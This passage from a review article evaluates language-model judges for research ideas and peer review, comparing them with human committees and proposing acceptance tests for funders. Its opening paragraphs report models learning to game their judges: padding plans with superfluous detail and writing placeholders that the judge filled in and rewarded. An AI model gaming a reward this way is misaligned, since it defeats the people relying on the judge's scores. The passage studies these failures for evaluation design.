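Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the plans as training progressed. After about 120 steps, the training judge's scores continued to rise but Claude's no longer kept pace. The training judge graded the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude graded them as less efficient. The later plans included more superfluous details, which may have misled the weaker training judge, so Goel and colleagues used the version of the model from step 100. Excessive detail, rather than vagueness, is what one might expect from training with a judge that checks for specific solutions.

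*Debate as Reward* describes both kinds of failure. During the judge's development, the model in training sometimes wrote ideas that were too long, or very specific but irrelevant, and sometimes vague, generic ones. It also learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the abstract of a real paper on the same question, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning and then rewarded the model for the match.

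The final version used two language models to debate whether an idea matched the real paper's method and a third to decide. On 177 examples labelled by experts, every match it accepted was correct, but it found only 30% of the real matches. The perfect precision is probably flattering, because the team had used the same examples to choose between versions of the judge. Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

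| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |

The trained model had an advantage in this comparison because it wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it picked as most novel. Some of the gain in novelty may therefore come from selection rather than training. The reward measured resemblance to an accepted paper, which is narrower than a judge's general opinion of quality.

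Tong and colleagues used their citation-trained judge to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas to published papers. A panel of three other language models chose its ideas over the untrained model's for 81.5% of the papers. When they used an ordinary judge for the reward, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training the judge on citations. Since language models did most of the evaluation, the trained model may have learned to write in a way that such models rate highly.

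Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *TIGER*. They trained a judge on one researcher's ratings of 2,000 ideas, then used the judge to train a small model to suggest ideas for that researcher. During this training, a language model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the judge scored it, so that persuasive wording alone would not earn a reward. A second judge subtracted points for problems such as unsupported claims and poor feasibility.

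Two PhD researchers compared the resulting ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, a larger but older model. One preferred the trained model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17, which could easily be chance. To test each safeguard, Gu and colleagues trained a version without it and had GPT-5.6 Terra compare that version's ideas with the full system's. GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings had also been used to train the judge in this test. The full system won 69 of 76 comparisons against the version without the second judge, so checking the substance of the ideas evidently helped. It won 45 of 76 against the version without neutral rewriting, which could be chance.

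In all these studies, the evaluators rated ideas that nobody had carried out. Si and colleagues found that expert ratings of model-written ideas fell sharply after researchers carried them out, so a higher rating after training doesn't show that the ideas work better.

Yang and Shi could check generated claims against tables of finished experiments. Revising a workflow to raise a judge's score had cut the share of true claims by about half or more. They also ran the same kind of search with a reward for claims that were true and that other models had doubted. This search found a workflow that drafts 30 claims, then tells the model to keep ten that it considers likely but expects other models to doubt. For Claude Sonnet on one of the two tables, the workflow raised the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. It also produced about 1.8 more true claims per run of ten than a panel of other models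 had expected. However, Sonnet doesn't seem to have followed the instruction literally. When asked separately, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had rejected. Yang and Shi had picked this workflow out of 19 evaluations before confirming it in new runs, and about ten recurring claims accounted for much of the gain.

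## Comparing judges with human reviewers and deciding what to trust them with

Whether a flawed judge is worth using depends on what it would replace. Human reviewers also disagree with one another, miss errors and are swayed by good writing.

### How often human committees agree

The NeurIPS conference has twice measured how often its reviewing committees disagree about the same paper. In 2021, its organisers picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, who didn't know about the duplication. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. The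 2014 results were similar, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

The 23% figure slightly understates disagreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and each of these counts as an agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers, compared with 39% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.31. The judges that researchers compared with ICLR decisions reached a kappa of 0.11 at best, though a committee has the advantage of several reviewers and can read the authors' replies.

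The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for oral or spotlight presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A judge that disagrees with a conference about its top papers may therefore be no worse than a second committee. In the panel study, a single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did.

### How presentation affects human reviewers

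*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2022) tested how the quality of writing affects people's judgments of papers. Thirty economists each judged five papers by PhD students in their original version and five others after language editing. They rated the edited versions 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference, according to results quoted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2022). They spent less than eight minutes on each paper (Conversable Economist, 2024), and slower readers might depend less on the writing.

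Model judges hardly reacted to native-like English but did penalise hedging. Nobody seems to have tested whether human reviewers penalise it as much.

The evidence on promotional wording and claims of novelty comes from real funding decisions. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Applications with one more promotional word per 100 words had 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record and other factors. For an application with the average 16.8% chance of success, that would mean a chance of about 23%.

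This doesn't prove that the promotional words caused the applications to be funded, because applicants with better ideas may describe them more enthusiastically. Applications with more promotional words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, which Peng and colleagues use as a measure of innovativeness. Of the two, only the promotional words predicted funding. Peng and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed the wording, but a computer, not grant reviewers, assessed the results.

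### Claude's reviews against paid experts

The strongest evidence for AI reviews comes from King and Worthington. They used all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted between 2019 and 2026 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives authors feedback before they approach a journal. For the 134 human reviews, specialists chose reviewers from other institutions, and rapidPeer paid the reviewers well to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality as high or very high.

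Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions, either with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools or with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. With web search, Claude won 132 of 134 comparisons, and in the other two GPT-5.5's choice depended on the order. GPT-5.5 saw only the reviews in these comparisons, but *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports nearly the same result when GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript.

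Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing which review was Claude's, and chose Claude's in 26 of 30 judgments. According to an account on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网, 2026), the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time and with GPT-5.5 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose Claude's review practically every time, so the 87% is the same 26 out of 30 and isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 judges well.

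The first figure suggests that all three editors saw the same ten pairs. If so, the numbers imply that most of the editors preferred Claude's review in nine pairs and the human's in one. If a coin flip decided each pair, Claude would win at least nine only about 1% of the time, so the preference is probably real, but the sample is only ten manuscripts.

A separate check measured the reviews' accuracy, so its results are harder to attribute to taste. A model compared individual statements in the reviews with the manuscripts and counted a statement as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer complained that robustness checks were missing when the manuscript included them. EconoTimes (2026), in *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments by Claude without web search were wrong (5.5%), compared with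 152 of 956 by the experts (15.9%). Sina reports that people rechecked 90 of the checking model's verdicts and disagreed with three, all of which had wrongly counted against Claude.

### What a model's preference between reviews can show

King and Worthington tested whether length or style explained Claude's wins. According to Sina, Claude's reviews won all 44 comparisons with human reviews of similar length. The human reviews still won none after Claude rewrote them in its own style.

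But rewriting can't remove a shared preference about content. If GPT-5.5 equates quality with coverage, a review with one decisive criticism will lose to a review with fifteen competent ones, whatever the style. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) objects that a language model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and that the editors may not have known the papers' fields. The editors also hadn't read the manuscripts, so a plausible but mistaken criticism could have impressed them. Erz adds that nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a range that includes purely qualitative work.

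The study also didn't test scores, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper deserves publication. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the comments improved the papers. They disclose that they created and run rapidPeer.

A better method is to have specialists check every criticism against the paper. The CMU Paper Reviewer team did this and found that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarises research, 45 scientists checked more than 2,900 criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. Matching or beating the top reviewer on about half the papers is impressive, but far from winning every comparison. GPT-5.2 is an older model than Opus 4.8, which may explain part of the difference.

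### Two journal studies that seem to disagree

King and Worthington cite two comparisons on journal submissions with opposite results. The first, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal that had accepted half of them. Two editors scored the reviews without knowing who had written them, giving the AI reviews an average of 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The AI's recommendation matched the journal's decision on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%). Excluding ties, the majority of human reviewers matched it on 23 of 32 (71.9%).

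The sample is too small to support Zancanaro and colleagues' conclusion that the AI reviews are "non-inferior" to human reviews at matching editors' decisions. The 95% interval runs from about 26 points worse than people to 17 points better. The comparison is also biased in both directions. The journal's editors had read the human reviews before deciding, which makes those reviews more likely to match their decisions. The models could search the web, and all 40 papers were eventually published, so the models may have found the published versions, which would favor them.

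Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (2026) found that human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. *Just Ask the Model* describes the AI reviews in that study as less focused on interpretation and originality. A review can be clear, balanced and precise and still cover a narrower range of problems.

### The AAAI-26 deployment

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AI reviews on live submissions to AAAI-26. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one review labelled as AI-generated and at least two human reviews. The AI review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and it did not replace any human reviewer. A language model assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, then criticised and revised its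 own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses scoring individual reviews from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67) and raising points they hadn't considered (by 0.61). They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). The most common complaint about the AI reviews in written comments was weak judgment of novelty, significance and impact.

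Everyone knew which review was the AI's, and the respondents volunteered. Committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of those about human reviews. Authors may resent human reviews that came with low scores, and the AI reviews had no scores, which may explain some of the AI's advantage.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review changed their evaluation.

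Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It found 76.4% of the correctness errors but only 44.8% of the significance errors, which fits the complaints.

An official AI review differs from a reviewer privately consulting a chatbot, as some ICML 2026 reviewers did despite a ban. Rules on private use vary by conference, so a reviewer needs to check the current year's instructions, especially before uploading a confidential manuscript to an outside service.

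### Giving authors feedback

The evidence now supports using language models to give authors feedback on their papers. An author who knows the work can ignore a bad comment, so errors mainly waste time. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) likewise interprets King and Worthington's results as support for using AI to improve papers, but not to decide what to publish.

A research group should first run the judge on about 20 of its own drafts and have the authors mark each comment as right, wrong or trivial. They should be most sceptical of comments about novelty and importance.

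### Flagging errors

A judge can also flag errors if a person checks each one. Tools differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. On the CMU team's benchmark, their own tool made 4.7 criticisms per paper, and 95.5% of them held up. OpenAIReview made 18.6 per paper, and 57.6% held up. The CMU tool therefore gave roughly 4.5 good criticisms per paper and almost no bad ones, while OpenAIReview gave nearly 11 good ones and about eight bad ones. An editor with little time may prefer the CMU tool, and an author who wants to find every mistake may prefer OpenAIReview.

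The first test is to plant errors in papers from the relevant field and give the judge both the altered papers and clean copies. A paper the judge doesn't flag still needs a human reviewer. If a judge has a 64% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, it will miss at least one in about three quarters of papers that contain three errors.

### Ranking for attention

Here a judge decides which items people read first or most carefully. Good work that it ranks near the bottom may never get a proper reading. Suppose experts read only the half of a pool that the judge ranks highest. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the experts will miss about 16% of the best tenth of the pool. With a correlation of 0.15, they will miss about 40%.

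A judge should therefore change how much attention an item gets, but not reduce it to zero. It first needs the matched-pair rewriting test, because otherwise applicants who write plainly would lose attention to those who write more grandly. It also needs a correlation check on the pool it will rank.

### Deciding acceptance or funding

The evidence doesn't support letting a judge decide alone. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, human reviewers rejected 73% of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that accepted less than a quarter of submissions. Four accepted nearly all of the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. Those shares would be less surprising if the sample over-represented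 accepted papers. Other models recommended major revision or rejection for most articles in a set that leading journals had already published.

The best argument for using model judges more widely is that human decisions are also poor. If a conference repeated its review, half of its accepted papers would change, and authors wait weeks for the result. A model's faults are also easier to measure, because a conference can test it on a thousand matched pairs overnight and can't do the same with thousands of volunteers. If a model judges a paper as well as the third reviewer does, requiring that reviewer wastes a scientist's time.

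The best argument for limiting what we trust model judges with is that human reviewers' errors are at least partly independent. Suppose a good paper has a 50% chance of rejection at each of three conferences. All three reject it one time in eight if they decide independently, but half the time if they rely on the same judge and it repeats its verdict. Authors can also study a single judge and write for it. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with a letter about any disagreements. That would help authors fix real problems, but it would also let them reword a paper until the AI review contained no objections.

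The case for wider use of judges is stronger for adding comments to human reviews than for making final decisions. Before giving a judge any vote, a conference or funder should measure how often the judge approves weak work and rejects sound work. The next step would be to randomly assign submissions to review with or without the judge. *The present and future of peer review* calls such trials the most rigorous design but warns that consent and participation are hard to get.

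### A worked acceptance check

Suppose a foundation receives 1,000 proposals a year, and two experts read each one. It wants a judge to pick out the weakest 250, which one person would then read quickly. The foundation fixes the model version, the prompt and the number of runs, then takes a random 200 of last year's proposals, each already rated by two experts. The pass marks below are illustrative.

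| Test | What the foundation does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Scores 10 proposals ten times each, on a 10-point scale | Standard deviation of at most 0.5 |
| Agreement | Scores all 200 and finds the experts' top 50 | At most 5 of them in the judge's bottom 50 |
| Framing | Has a model write grand and plain versions of 100 proposals, and a person check that the content matches | Average difference of at most 0.2 points |
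| Flaws | Plants one serious flaw, such as a missing control group, in each of 60 well-rated proposals | Lower score for at least 45 |

In the agreement test, a judge whose scores were unrelated to the experts' ratings would put 12 or 13 of the top 50 in its bottom 50. A judge with a correlation of 0.15 would put about 10 there and pass 6% of the time. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 would put about four there and pass roughly five times in six. The foundation should also compare its two experts with each other in the same way. If one expert's top 50 often appear in the other's bottom 50, the ratings are too noisy for this test.

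The foundation can fix poor repeatability by averaging more runs, but failing any of the other tests should stop the plan. The foundation shouldn't use a judge that fails on framing or flaws, even if it agrees well with the experts, because applicants will adapt once they learn about it. If the foundation changes the prompt after a failure, it needs a fresh sample of proposals, since a prompt adjusted to these 200 may pass by luck.

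A judge that passes still needs to be checked while it is in use. Each year, the foundation picks 50 of the 250 low-ranked proposals at random and gives them the full two-expert review, without telling the experts which proposals these are. If the foundation funds 15% of all proposals, a judge that ranks no better than chance would leave seven or eight fundable ones among the 50, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would leave one or two. If the experts find five or more fundable proposals, the foundation stops using the judge and gives the other 200 a full review. It repeats the whole check whenever the provider changes the model.
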